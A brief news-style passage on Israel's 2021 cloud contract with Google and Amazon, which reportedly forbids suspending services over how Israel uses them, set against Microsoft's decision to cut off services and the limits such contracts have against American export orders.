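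Israel had tried to guard against a cut-off before the Microsoft case. Its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon reportedly forbids the companies from suspending services because of how Israel uses them. A similar contract with Microsoft might have prevented its decision, but it would not protect Israel from an American export order.
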